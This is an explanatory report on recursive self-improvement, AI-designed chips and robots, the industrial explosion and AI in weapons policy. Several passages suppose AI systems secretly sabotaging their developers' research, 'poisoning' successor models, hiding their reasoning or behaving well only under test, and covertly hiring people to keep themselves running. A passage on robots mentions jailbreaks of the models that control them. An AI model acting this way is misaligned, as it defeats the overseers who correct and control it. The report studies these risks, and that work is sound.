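People who disagree about whether recursive self-improvement has begun are often defining it differently. In a July research note, METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do on their own, noted that some people use the term for any feedback from AI to AI research and others only for fully autonomous growth. Recursive self-improvement began years ago under the loosest definition, when researchers started using AI to write code and generate training data, but it has not begun under the strictest.

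Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, avoid the term and ask whether AI progress could keep accelerating with no growth in human labour or compute. Their model also covers the present situation, where people still do much of the research. Doubling software efficiency then raises research effort by less than a factor of two, so an $r$ slightly above 1 isn't enough. The condition is that three quantities multiply to more than 1:

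$$r \times (\text{effort gained per unit of capability}) \times (\text{capability gained per unit of efficiency}) > 1.$$

They put $r$ at about 1, because software efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Past data suggest that doubling software efficiency raises the index by about 4.5 points. For the loop to sustain itself, those 4.5 points have to double research effort, so each point has to raise research productivity by about 15%. Their rough estimate is that each point has raised it by 9% since the launch of coding agents. At that rate, doubling software efficiency increases research effort by only about 50%, which is too little for the loop to accelerate by itself, though they say the 9% has been rising.

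This result is sensitive to its inputs. Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate that software efficiency grows tenfold a year when every stage of development is counted. With that figure and everything else unchanged, $r$ would be about 2.1, the threshold would fall to about 7%, and the 9% would already be above it. Other evidence points the opposite way. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If research inputs are growing much faster than threefold, $r$ is lower than Cunningham and colleagues assumed and the threshold is higher. They left this out because they thought AI labour was still a small part of total research spending, and companies don't publish the figure. In the July note, two of the paper's authors called the calibration "very loose" and said they couldn't rule out an extended and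 rapid acceleration.

Even a real acceleration might be narrow or brief. AI might become very good at tasks where a program can check the answer, such as making code run faster, and improve more slowly at everything else. Cunningham and colleagues also show how progress on one part of a job can reach a limit. If two steps in training each use half of the compute and AI systems cut one of them to almost nothing, the total compute only halves. After that, progress has to come from the other step.

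Most of the figures on how much AI research AI now does come from the companies themselves:

- Anthropic said in June 2026 that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code it merged, compared with under 5% before it released its coding agent, Claude Code, in preview. *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article about that report, shows code output per person rising eightfold.
- Anthropic's system card for another of its models, Claude Mythos Preview, gives a self-reported productivity gain of roughly fourfold.
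- A chart from OpenAI, which the programmer Simon Willison posted on his blog (Willison (2026)), shows the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents going from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August.

These numbers measure use, output and people's own impressions, not research progress. A team could merge eight times as much code and still wait for the same experiments to finish. METR's survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of between 1.4 and 2 times, smaller than Anthropic's. Cunningham and colleagues think the trend in such figures is clearly upwards, but their size is hard to interpret.

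METR ran one of the few outside checks, using the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set standard as quickly as possible. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents*, contestants had made training 33 times faster over 82 steps. METR estimated that each further 1% improvement took about 16 hours of human work, or roughly $2,500 at an assumed hourly rate of $150. It then had six AI models start from the March 2026 record with up to $10,000 in compute, and they made only small contributions.

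This was a hard test because it started from a point where people had already found most of the easy gains. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares AI to a robot that helps pick apples. It reports that several prominent researchers agree AI can now contribute to frontier research on its own, but say it picks only the low-hanging fruit. If they are right, later gains from AI research could be smaller than the early ones suggest. But an AI that steadily improves, like a robot that reaches slightly higher each month, would look much the same at first.

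### When checking falls behind

Speed matters to safety because people need time to find out what a new system does. In the $r=1.2$ series, a month-long safety test spans about a third of a doubling at the start, but two and a half doublings by the end of the second year. By then, the testers would be studying a system that its successors had already replaced. Anthropic acknowledges in *When AI builds itself* that full recursive self-improvement might increase the risk of people losing control.

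Another problem is that AI researchers could produce far more work than people can check. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has predicted an autonomous AI research intern by late 2026 and a fully automated research system by 2028. Lermen (2026), in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, cites this prediction and imagines 10,000 AI researchers, each producing about 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, or about a trillion tokens a day in total. A thousand people reading full-time at 250 words a minute would get through about 100 million words a day, so the AI researchers would write about 10,000 times as much as the people could read. Lermen expects the ratio to reach about a million by 2030 from growth in the supply of compute alone.

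The figure of 1,000 tokens a second looks too high for the largest models. Lermen takes it from a speed record that Nvidia announced for one model. Eth and Davidson assume about ten words a second for each copy of a leading model. At that speed, 10,000 agents would write about 100 times as much as 1,000 people could read, so the conclusion still holds.

A head of research doesn't read every line of her team's code. She relies on summaries, tests and colleagues who will tell her when something has gone wrong. Lermen argues that people overseeing AI researchers would have to depend on other AI systems for those summaries, and that these systems must be reliable enough to pick the right page out of 10,000. Monitors that read a model's written reasoning help, but models don't always write down the reasoning that produced their answers, and an AI researcher told to improve efficiency might switch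 to a design that reasons in numbers people can't read. People also stop double-checking a system that has usually been right, as studies of other kinds of automation have found.

Building a reliable overseer requires alignment research, which Lermen thinks AI will speed up less than capabilities research. Researchers can use benchmarks to measure whether a change made a model better at coding. On SWE-bench Verified, the set of software bug reports used in the self-modification experiments, leading models went from about 20% in 2024 to more than 85% by early 2026. There is no comparable score for honesty or willingness to accept correction, and a model that recognises a test can behave well just for the test. Some alignment work can be scored, though, and Anthropic has already had agents work on one such problem, how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. The size of the difference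 therefore probably depends on how many alignment questions researchers can make measurable.

### Would an AI system choose to improve itself?

The discussion so far takes for granted that AI systems would do the work. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that many of them would have good reason not to. He is a law professor, and he starts from the orthogonality and instrumental convergence theses and the difficulty of alignment. If these make a smarter AI system dangerous to people, then a smarter successor is dangerous to the AI that builds it. (Salib uses words like "fear" as metaphors. His argument needs only that the system acts as if it had reasons.)

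It might seem easier for an AI system to pass on its aims than it is for people, because it could copy its own objective into the successor. Salib works through why this could fail, using a system that makes paper clips:

1. The objective probably rewards the system for the clips that it makes itself. A successor with a copy of the objective gets rewarded for its own clips, so the two become rivals for the same metal, and the successor is better at getting it.
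2. Suppose the two share one objective, so that a clip made by either counts for both. The first system may still not care about clips as such. Training might have left it valuing the bending of metal, which used to earn the reward. The successor might discover that casting is more efficient and come to value that. It would make more clips, but from the first system's point of view it would be a failure.
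3. To pass on its actual aims, the first system would have to find them among its weights, and nobody knows how to do this reliably.
4. Exact copies need no retraining, but a copy whose aim is "maximise the metal that I bend" is also a rival.

Faster hardware seems the safest way for an AI to improve itself, but Salib thinks that getting it would be conspicuous, since the AI might have to build a chip factory, and that an AI running much faster might still end up with different priorities.

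Whether a system would hold back depends on three abilities: improving itself, recognising the danger, and aligning a successor. Salib thinks AI systems will probably gain these in order of difficulty, recognising the danger first and aligning a successor last. Most people can follow the argument for AI risk, few can advance the state of the art in AI, and no one has solved alignment. So he predicts progress would level off around human ability "at least if the AIs have their way", which would give people a fair chance of solving alignment before AI systems do.

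The argument works well against the simple claim that any capable system will start rewriting itself as soon as it can, but it is weaker against other kinds of improvement. An agent can build itself better tools or a better scaffold without changing its weights, and so keep most of its goals. Eth and Davidson cite an analysis in which single improvements of this kind often gave more than a fivefold gain in efficiency in particular domains. A system may also improve itself before it recognises the danger. The Darwin Gödel Machine improved its own coding by trial, error and selection, which didn't require it to model its own goals. Salib excludes tool-like systems of this sort because they aren't self-improving in his sense, but they would still speed up AI progress.

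Salib's argument, like the one about instrumental goals, depends on a system having goals that extend far enough into the future for a successor to threaten them. The dispositions of today's self-modifying agents drift, which suggests that the agents don't yet guard them closely.

The biggest difficulty is that developers, not AI systems, decide whether AI research happens. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* describes the leading American companies as already automating large parts of their research and engineering. Salib acknowledges that people could waste the pause by pushing AI to superhuman levels themselves, and considers whether AI systems might prevent this. A few of them, perhaps able to inspect one another's code, could cooperate better than rival companies or countries. They could corrupt research data, plant bugs and produce misleading results until the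 developers' efforts stalled.

Salib suggests that this might save people from building something worse. But a system that secretly sabotages its developers' research is already outside their control, even if this loss of control is less dangerous than the one it might prevent.

Refusing might not help the system much either. Salib points out that people tend to stop running old models once they have better ones. If another model or a human team will build the successor anyway, a system that refuses to help loses its only influence over the result. A misaligned system might do better to accept the job and try to make the successor share its aims. Eth and Davidson call this "poisoning" the development of later systems, and list it among the dangers that companies should be able to rule out before they automate their research. The misaligned system wouldn't have to solve alignment first, because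 by its standards even a small chance of a successor with roughly its aims would be better than none.

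## Can AI systems design and build their own chips, robots and factories?

The software loop runs on chips that people design, manufacture, power and repair. An AI system would depend on those people less if it could design the chips it runs on or a robot body, or manufacture chips or robots without people. Manufacturing them is much harder than designing them. AI systems have done part of the work of designing chips, and researchers have used algorithms to design simple robot bodies, but no AI system has manufactured chips or robots without people.

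### Laying out a chip

To design a chip, engineers first choose an architecture, which sets what the chip will do and how its parts divide the work. They then describe the circuits in a language such as Verilog, which looks like computer code, and test that description in simulation until they trust it. Specialised software turns the description into physical components, which the engineers arrange on the silicon. Finally, they send the layout file to a factory, a step called tape-out.

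Google's AlphaChip helps arrange a chip's large blocks, such as its memory arrays, whose positions affect how fast the chip runs and how much power it uses. Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* describes the task as a game in which the system starts with an empty grid, places one component at a time, and receives a reward at the end for the quality of the layout. Before working on a new chip, AlphaChip practises on blocks from earlier generations of Google's AI chips, the Tensor Processing Units (TPUs). Google says that AlphaChip does in hours what takes people weeks or months, that its layouts are "superhuman", and that every TPU generation since 2020 has used them.

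Other chip designers have disputed this for years. Markov (2023), in *The False Dawn*, complained that Google's original paper in *Nature* withheld most of the inputs needed to reproduce its results. He also cited two evaluations in which the method did worse than human designers, commercial software and simulated annealing. Simulated annealing is an old algorithm that makes random changes to a layout and keeps those that help and, early on, some that hurt, so that it doesn't get stuck.

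AlphaChip's creators replied in *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024) that one of these evaluations had not run their method properly. They said it had skipped the method's practice on earlier chips, used a twentieth as many programs to collect experience and half as many GPUs (the processors that do the training), stopped training too soon, and used test cases that didn't resemble modern chips.

These complaints are reasonable and testable. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023) later revised *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* to address them. They doubled the length of training, raised the number of collecting programs from 26 to 256, tested the pre-trained version that Google had released, and added test chips in a more modern technology. AlphaChip trains on a quick stand-in for quality, which combines the length of the wires with how crowded the components and wiring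 are. Cheng and colleagues instead judged the final layouts with a commercial tool that measures power, performance and area. Human experts and simulated annealing still did better than AlphaChip, with far less computing.

*Benchmarking End-to-End Performance of AI-Based Chip Placement Algorithms* (Wang et al., 2025) tested six AI layout methods on 20 circuits and also found the final power, performance and area unsatisfactory.

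Google can test AlphaChip on its real chips, and it would probably not keep using a tool that made them worse. But its published comparison is with its own design team, and outsiders don't have the data to repeat it. On public tests, the critics have the better evidence. Self-improvement depends on how much AI adds to the optimisation software that chip designers already had, and the public evidence suggests that it adds little in chip layout.

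### Improving circuits

The evidence is better for small circuits. AlphaEvolve, another Google system, uses language models to propose changes to a program, scores the results automatically, and builds on the best ones. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that the system rewrote the Verilog for an arithmetic circuit that multiplies matrices, which is most of what an AI chip does. It removed unnecessary bits from the circuit, which engineers had already heavily optimised. After checks confirmed that the new circuit still gave correct results, Google added it to the design of an upcoming TPU.

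Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that by the following year the system had become a regular tool for designing TPUs. In two days, it had also found better rules for which data a chip should keep in its cache, a job that used to take months of human effort. Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, called one of its circuits "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that it was built directly into the silicon.

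Engineers can accept a counterintuitive circuit because they can check that it computes the same function as the old one. An AI researcher's new training method and the aims of a successor system are much harder to check.

AlphaEvolve also gives a small example of AI improving itself. It runs on Google's Gemini models, and it found a way to make one step in training those models 23% faster, which cut total training time by 1%.

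OpenAI used AI more widely on Jalapeño, its first chip. TechInsights' *OpenAI Jalapeño* reports that OpenAI developed the chip with the chip company Broadcom and that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes it. OpenAI says AI helped its team get from initial design to tape-out in nine months by exploring implementations and shortening the cycle of designing and checking. Tom's Hardware's *Silicon is starting to design silicon* lists some of the gains over human designs. AI improved one multiplier by 56% and two other arithmetic circuits by 21% and 10%, and cut the area of two larger units by 10% and 8%.

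Nine months is fast, since Tom's Hardware puts the usual time for a custom chip at one and a half to two years. But AI was not the only reason, because Broadcom reuses a lot of its logic from one customer's chip to the next. The nine months may also leave out early work, as Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026) count about 16 months from hiring the first team to tape-out.

OpenAI also didn't design Jalapeño for training new models. Its head of hardware, Richard Ho, told Axios (*OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance*, 2026) that the company would still need chips from Nvidia and AMD. So far, the chip helps OpenAI run its models more cheaply but does little to help it train new ones.

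### Agents that design whole processors

Some researchers have tried to automate the entire design of a processor. The system in *Pushing the Limits of Machine Design* (2023) received examples of the inputs and outputs a processor should have, and produced a matching circuit in under five hours. The processor could run Linux at about the speed of an Intel chip from the early 1990s. Human engineers took about 5,000 hours of work to design an equivalent.

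In *Design Conductor*, Krishna, Krishna and Chin (2026) of the chip design company Verkor describe giving their AI agent 219 words of requirements for a simple processor. In twelve hours, the agent wrote the circuits, tested and corrected them, and produced a layout file ready for a factory. No factory has made the processor. Kundu points out in *An AI agent just designed a complete RISC-V CPU from scratch* that Verkor checked the processor only in simulation, using an academic model of a manufacturing process, and that it is about as fast as a cheap laptop chip from 2011.

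Verkor's follow-up, *Design Conductor 2.0* (2026), reports that the first agent reasoned poorly about architecture and timing and needed a very precise specification. Some people in the industry also suspected that the underlying models had seen similar open-source processors in training. The newer agent spent about 80 hours designing a less familiar circuit, intended to speed up a method for compressing a language model's working memory. This reduces the worry about memorised designs, although the evidence still comes from the company selling the agent.

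Redwood, an AI chip from the start-up Architect Labs, went further in one respect. Two human architects wrote the specification, and according to the company its AI then generated and checked the logic and wrote the firmware, all in under two weeks. Redwood can run models with more than a billion weights, but it runs on a reprogrammable chip that imitates the design. Architect Labs has never sent the design to be manufactured, so its claim of 3.4 times the performance per watt of a small Nvidia computer is based on a projection.

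People make the important decisions even in research designed to give agents a lot of freedom. In *LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation* (2026), a person set the goals, suggested directions such as letting the processor execute instructions out of order, approved the work and decided when to stop. Agents did the detailed design, wrote the circuits and checked them, and one model could assign tasks to others and review the results. A person in this role reads only a small part of the work, as Lermen expects people overseeing AI researchers will, but can still refuse to have the chip made.

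### Designing and growing robot bodies

Designing a robot body is harder to automate because the result has to work in the physical world. In 2023 Sam Kriegman of Northwestern University and his colleagues gave a program a simulated block of soft material and the goal of walking. The program calculated how small changes to the body would affect its speed and altered the body accordingly. After 26 seconds on an ordinary computer, it had designed a three-legged body that could walk. The researchers cast the body in silicone rubber using a printed mould, and it walked when they pumped air in and out of it. The program designed only the body's shape, not motors, batteries, sensors or anything that could make another robot.

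In 2025, engineers at Columbia University built robots out of identical bars that can lengthen, shorten and join to one another with magnets. Loose bars crawled together into flat shapes, which then folded themselves into three-dimensional robots. One pyramid-shaped robot picked up an extra bar and used it as a walking stick, which made it about two-thirds faster downhill. Such a robot could repair itself or grow by taking parts from others. But people had made all the bars, and the robots could not make more.

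Robots already help build other robots. The Japanese company Fanuc has for years used its industrial robots to assemble new ones, in plants that can run for long stretches with nobody on the floor. In 2025 the American company Figure announced a factory where it wants its humanoid robots to help build more of themselves. These plants still depend on chips, metal and electricity from outside suppliers, and on engineers who plan production and deal with breakdowns. Whether robots can reproduce without people therefore depends on the whole supply chain, most of which is outside the robot factory.

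### Three loops that start at different times

Davidson and colleagues describe three feedback loops through which AI could speed up its own progress. In the software loop, AI systems improve training methods and other software, as the last section described. In the chip technology loop, they do all the research and design work of companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, which makes the machines that print chips. The same factories can then make better chips. In the chip production loop, robots mine the materials and build and run more chip factories.

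| Loop | Main delay | Chance it accelerates by itself | Room for growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | about 3 months to train a leading model | about 50% | about 10^13-fold |
| Chip technology | many months to make a new stock of chips | about 65% | about 10^6-fold |
| Chip production | years to build new factories | about 80% | about 10^5-fold |

Manufacturing causes most of the delay in the chip technology loop. A factory can start printing a new design within weeks, but Nvidia's revenue from AI chips has doubled about every 12 months, which suggests it would take about a year to make as many chips as already exist. A developer could shorten the wait by using a larger share of the new chips for its largest training runs.

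Davidson and colleagues also expect people to automate the loops in this order. Software is entirely virtual, and AI companies can train AI on their own employees' work. Much of the knowledge in chip research passes from master to apprentice in other companies, and its experiments are physical, so AI companies would have less data and slower feedback. Chip production adds a huge range of physical tasks, and robotics has progressed slowly.

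The slowest loop is the most likely to accelerate because machines that can build every kind of machine have returns of at least one, more or less by definition. Twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, and if they also improve robot technology even slightly, each doubling takes less time than the one before. Software research is not guaranteed such returns. For chips, Davidson and colleagues cite historical data in which each doubling of research inputs led to five doublings of computing power per dollar, though they expect a lower figure when only the thinking that goes into research doubles. All the percentages in the table are their judgments and leave out human obstacles such as regulation and war.

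The loops would also involve different countries and companies. Davidson and colleagues think that an intelligence explosion driven by software alone would probably happen first in the United States and concentrate power in the hands of whoever owned the AI chips and algorithms. One that needed better chips would also involve countries such as Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, and one that needed many more factories might involve China and the Gulf states. The slower paths would therefore need more governments and companies to cooperate, and more of them could refuse.

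### The industrial explosion

The chip production loop is part of a larger process described in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note from Forethought, which also published the work on the three loops. The note describes growth that speeds up because robots and factories build more and better robots and factories. It is presented as rough, with less confidence in its conclusions than usual, and expects three stages.

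In the first, AI systems direct human workers, for example by watching through a phone camera and advising each worker in real time, so no new robots are needed. Forethought guesses that better instruction would double output, better-run organisations would triple it, and people moving from office jobs to manual work would double it again, for a total of about tenfold. That looks generous, because it is hard to change how a factory works. The estimate also assumes that AI could bring the average firm up to the level of the best ones, which differ in more than management.

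In the second stage, robots replace the human workers. Forethought expects a network of factories in which machines make parts for other machines and the whole network can reproduce itself, rather than a single robot that copies itself. In the third stage, nanotechnology, very small machines assemble larger objects. Smaller things tend to reproduce faster, as bacteria do, but engineers have no design for general-purpose machines of this kind, so this stage is the most speculative part of the argument.

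How quickly growth starts depends on how long the robots would take to double in number. Forethought estimates this in two ways:

1. In a year, American manufacturing produces about half the value of the machines and buildings it uses. If all of that output went into new machines and buildings, the stock would double in about two years. AI systems running the factories well could cut this by a factor of two to four, to a year or less.
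2. A humanoid robot that worked day and night, at twice the average worker's pace, might do about $240,000 of work a year. If it cost $100,000 to make, it would pay for itself in five months. But renting space in an existing factory costs less than building a new one, and building in a hurry costs more still, which pushes the time up to one or two years. Removing the cost of human engineers brings it back down to about one.

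Both methods give an estimate of roughly a year, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because both use today's prices. The first method counts plants that make bread and shampoo, which nobody could quickly switch to making machine tools. It also leaves out the mines, power stations and roads that supply the factories and would have to grow too.

Then there is the question of how much the pace picks up. Manufacturers get better at making things as they make more of them. Forethought's figures from other industries suggest that the number of robots would double between one and five times before robots became twice as easy to make, and at that point the pace of doubling would double too. Suppose the first doubling takes a year and the pace doubles after every $k$ doublings. Ten doublings, which make about a thousand times as many robots, then take

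$$T = \sum_{j=0}^{9} 2^{-\lfloor j/k \rfloor} \text{ years},$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. For $k=2$ this is $2(1+\tfrac12+\tfrac14+\tfrac18+\tfrac1{16})$, or about 3.9 years. For $k=5$ it is $5(1+\tfrac12)$, or 7.5 years. The most recent doubling of the world's robots took six years, and at that rate ten doublings would take 60.

| Assumption | Time for ten doublings | Length of the last doubling |
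|---|---|---|
| Starts at 1 year, pace doubles every 2 doublings | 3.9 years | 23 days |
| Same, but no doubling takes less than 6 months | 6 years | 6 months |
| Starts at 1 year, pace doubles every 5 doublings | 7.5 years | 6 months |
| Stays at the recent 6 years | 60 years | 6 years |

If the first doubling took two years instead of one, the two accelerating cases without a minimum would take 7.8 and 15 years. The results therefore depend most on the assumption that AI can cut the doubling time from six years to about one. How quickly it falls after that changes the total by a few years.

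In the fastest case, the last doubling takes 23 days. Forethought thinks doublings in days or weeks are physically possible because fruit flies, which have brains, can double their numbers in days, and rats can do it in about six weeks. These animals show that complicated objects can be copied quickly, but a rat grows from food that is already there, whereas building more robots and factories would require opening mines for materials such as copper first.

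### What would slow it down

Chip factories are a bottleneck because they take years to build and need equipment from a few specialised companies, whose engineers have learned much of their work from one another. If robots could make every part of a robot except its chips, the number of working robots still couldn't grow faster than the supply of chips. The same is true of any other part the robots can't make, however small its share of the cost.

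Minerals and energy raise a similar problem. Doubling the number of robots would take roughly twice as much metal in total, and twice as much electricity unless the new robots used less power. Davidson and colleagues reply that innovation has more than made up for past scarcity of raw materials. But that happened over decades, which gave companies time to find new deposits and invent substitutes, so it is weaker evidence about an economy that doubles every year. Forethought's main calculation leaves out resource limits. Forethought also roughly estimates that the doubling time would fall below a day before the Earth ran out of room for robots, but this estimate concerns the final limit, not shortages along the way.

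Construction takes time too. Forethought notes that companies usually need one to two years to build a new factory, and that doubling the number of robots in five months would mean building factories in weeks, about 50 times faster. With enough effort, developers have built some very ambitious factories in less than a year, but the extra cost of rushing rises steeply.

None of these obstacles is permanent. Robots that could do all physical work could also dig mines and build power stations, and AI systems might design robots that need fewer scarce parts. In Forethought's podcast conversation *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill argue that the case for recursive improvement is stronger for physical industry than for software. They may well be right about the long run, but the obstacles affect the early doublings most, when robots can do only some of the work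 and people have to do the rest. If the doubling time starts at six years rather than one, later acceleration can't quickly make up the difference, and nobody has yet shown robots doubling at close to the one-year rate.

### Why dependence on people matters

An AI system that needs people to supply its power, repairs and spare parts can't get rid of them without shutting itself down. So if it has an instrumental reason to keep running, it also has a reason to keep those people alive and working. An industrial explosion would remove this protection. Forethought lists an earlier possible AI takeover among the consequences of a fast industrial explosion.

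Even now, the protection works only on a system that plans ahead and understands what it depends on. An agent that is trying to finish its current task, and has access to something dangerous, won't hold back just because its data centre will eventually need a new transformer.

Also, an AI system that needs some people doesn't need all of them, and it doesn't need them to know what they are working for. A misaligned system that controlled an electricity company's accounts and email could hire and pay contractors to repair the transformers without telling them who their client was. Arrangements like this would become ordinary in Forethought's first stage, in which AI systems direct human workers. People would still do all the physical work, but they would be used to taking instructions from a machine.

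An AI system's dependence on human labour is much better protection against extinction than against loss of control. Workers could refuse to work, but they would have to notice the problem, agree about it and act together while the system offered high pay to anyone who carried on. Existing chips would also keep working for some time after new supplies stopped, so a strike might take a long time to have any effect.

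People would probably give up this protection gradually, for good reasons. Robots that do dangerous or tedious work make people richer and safer, and Forethought expects rival states to compete for the military technology that cheap physical labour would allow. If mines, power stations and chip factories each replace their workers to save money, a self-sufficient AI system could become possible without any company wanting one.

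### Harm from robots today

AI can already hurt people through machines that companies build for it. Embodied AI means AI that senses and acts in the physical world through a robot, vehicle or other machine. *Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey et al., 2025) cites several reports of more industrial injuries after companies brought in AI-controlled robots. It also describes research in which people got past the safety training of the language models that control commercial robots, which could let an attacker make a robot run into someone or detonate explosives. Robots with cameras and microphones can collect private information as they move around a home, and courts have not settled who is liable when a highly autonomous machine injures someone. Robots can also make dangerous mistakes. One might put a full glass on a tilted table, or behave well in simulation and badly in a real room. Safeguards built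 for chatbots prevent only some of these problems. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang et al., 2026) explains that a model can refuse every request with harmful wording and still carry out a harmless-sounding one in a dangerous way, because checking the wording of a request doesn't check how the robot moves. False signals can also make a vehicle's sensors miss an obstacle. A robot's mistake may hurt someone before anyone notices it, whereas a chatbot's wrong answer does no physical harm until somebody acts on it.

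## How much control over weapons do AI systems have today?

Weapons are built to hurt people, whereas factory and household robots do so by accident. Armed forces have let software fire some weapons for decades. An autonomous weapon, which selects and attacks targets by itself, can be very simple, while a highly capable AI system may have no access to weapons.

### From remote control to full autonomy

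The usual way to compare weapons is by how much people still do when the weapon attacks.

| Level | What people do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Remote control | Steer the machine, pick the target and fire | MQ-9 Reaper, an American drone |
| Human in the loop | Pick or approve each target and leave the rest to the machine | Javelin, an American anti-tank missile |
| Human on the loop | Watch, and stop the weapon if it is about to make a mistake | Patriot, an American air-defence system, in automatic mode |
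| Full autonomy | Activate the weapon | Harpy, an Israeli drone that attacks radars |

The crew of a Reaper drone flies it by satellite link from a ground station, which may be on another continent. A soldier with a Javelin picks out a tank through the sight, and the missile follows the tank's heat image while the soldier takes cover. In automatic mode, a Patriot battery fires at whatever its software classes as a threat unless the crew stops it. The Harpy, a design more than thirty years old, circles over an area until it detects an enemy radar and then dives at it. Its operators choose the area and the time, but not which radar it attacks.

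A weapon's level of autonomy depends on how people use it as well as on how they built it. A Patriot crew, for example, can switch to approving each shot. Under the main American policy on these weapons, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the same homing missile can be either autonomous or semi-autonomous, which is the policy's term for a human in the loop. A missile that looks for its target only after launch is semi-autonomous if the pilot's tactics make it likely that the missile will see only the tanks the pilot chose. It is autonomous if the pilot fires it into an area where there are probably some tanks of a certain model, because a model of tank is not a specific target.

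A human on the loop can stop a mistaken attack only if they doubt the system's judgment and have enough time to intervene. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three aircrew. The software had mistaken the Tornado for a missile, and the crew had little time to question it.

### Programs that recognise targets and agents that plan

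Most of the AI inside weapons is narrow. For example, developers train a target-recognition program on labelled images, and it then labels camera pictures and gives each label a score, such as "tank, 0.93". It can mistake a tractor or a decoy for a tank. These errors may kill people, but the program doesn't plan beyond the current picture, so it can't gain anything by deceiving its operators or avoiding being switched off. Testers can measure how often it is wrong, at least in conditions like the ones they tested.

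The worry about misalignment applies to a general AI agent that plans attacks or assigns tasks to weapons. An officer might tell such an agent to stop rocket fire from a district. The agent could then search intelligence reports, send a drone to look at a farm, rank the possible launch sites and draft an order to attack one. While working towards its goal over many steps, it may meet an obstacle, such as a rule that a lawyer must review the target. Its training affects how it responds, but nobody can predict that response by inspecting its weights.

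The levels in the table don't capture this difference. The Harpy is fully autonomous, yet nobody needs to worry that it has the wrong goals. A planning agent might be unable to fire a weapon, and a person might approve every shot, but the agent would still choose which targets that person sees. Its influence over who dies could be much greater than "human in the loop" suggests.

### What armed forces have used

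Drones cause about 70% of Russian casualties in Ukraine, according to an estimate in The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. That figure covers drones of all kinds, and a human pilot steers most of the small ones by video. Jamming creates pressure towards autonomy because it cuts the radio link between pilot and drone. One remedy is to trail a thin optical fibre behind the drone. Another keeps a human in the loop but lets a program take over for the last stretch, so that the pilot marks a vehicle on the screen and the drone follows it without further instructions.

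In June 2025, Ukraine's security service smuggled drones into Russia in trucks and attacked air bases far from the front. The service said that some drones lost their signal and used AI to continue along a planned route, and that their warheads then detonated automatically at the designated target. The planners had already chosen which aircraft to attack, and from this account it appears that the software did not select targets itself.

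The human role is less clear for the V2U, a Russian drone. Ukrainian military intelligence said in 2025 that the drone could search for and select targets without an operator. The claim comes from Russia's enemy, but Ukraine had captured wreckage to examine. Even if the claim is accurate, it doesn't show how often Russian units use the drone this way, or what limits on area and time they set.

It is even harder to find out what general AI models have done in war. American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* cites an Al Jazeera report that the US military used Claude in the January 2026 operation that captured Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro. Claude could have been used for anything from summarising documents to planning the raid.

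The Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic at the end of February 2026, and the Iran war began within days, but the department kept using the company's model, Claude. It is unclear how much Claude or any other general model helped to choose targets in Iran, or how carefully people checked the suggestions. Anthropic can't settle this either, because it can't directly see how the military uses Claude.

### What the American rules require

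The US Defense Department's 2023 policy, Directive 3000.09, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander could do this by deciding when and where to launch a weapon that then finds its own targets. The directive doesn't require a human in the loop, though readers often think it does, and it bans no type of autonomous weapon.

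For most autonomous weapons, the directive sets out a process:

1. Before formal development, the under secretaries for policy and for research, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, must all approve the weapon. They check, among other things, that the design keeps attacks within the area and time the commander intends, accounts for the risk to anyone who isn't a target, and has passed a first legal review.
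2. Testers try the weapon in realistic conditions against opponents who adapt. They also look for behaviour that nobody anticipated.
3. Before the weapon enters service, three senior officials must approve it again, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the one for research. Operators must be able to understand the weapon and switch it off, and engineers must be able to reprogram it quickly if it misbehaves.
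4. After that, the military collects data on the weapon and retests it when the software changes.

Weapons that do not need the senior approvals include semi-autonomous weapons and supervised systems that defend bases, ships and vehicles against incoming objects, such as Patriot when it shoots at missiles. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the approvals when there is an urgent military need.

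If the algorithms, targets or intended surroundings of an approved weapon change substantially, officials must review it again. This rule works well when engineers make the changes, because they know they made them. It would be harder to apply to an agent that modifies itself. The coding agent that took notes on bug fixes lost almost half its refusals as a result, without anyone editing its code. Somebody would have had to notice the change before requesting a new review.

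The Department of Defense also excluded cyberspace capabilities from the directive, so an AI agent that broke into an enemy's power network would not need these approvals, even though a blackout can kill people. Other rules cover military hacking. The directive doesn't apply to systems that aren't weapons, either, so it arguably doesn't cover a planning agent on a headquarters computer, which is the kind of AI system for which misalignment matters most.

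The Pentagon also needs people to carry out its AI policies. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes an October report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress. The office surveyed officials on ten military AI projects, some of which identify targets. Four of the officials said their project's requirements weren't aligned with the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI, and three didn't know whether anyone would monitor the system in use. The division that teaches these principles had filled three of its ten posts.

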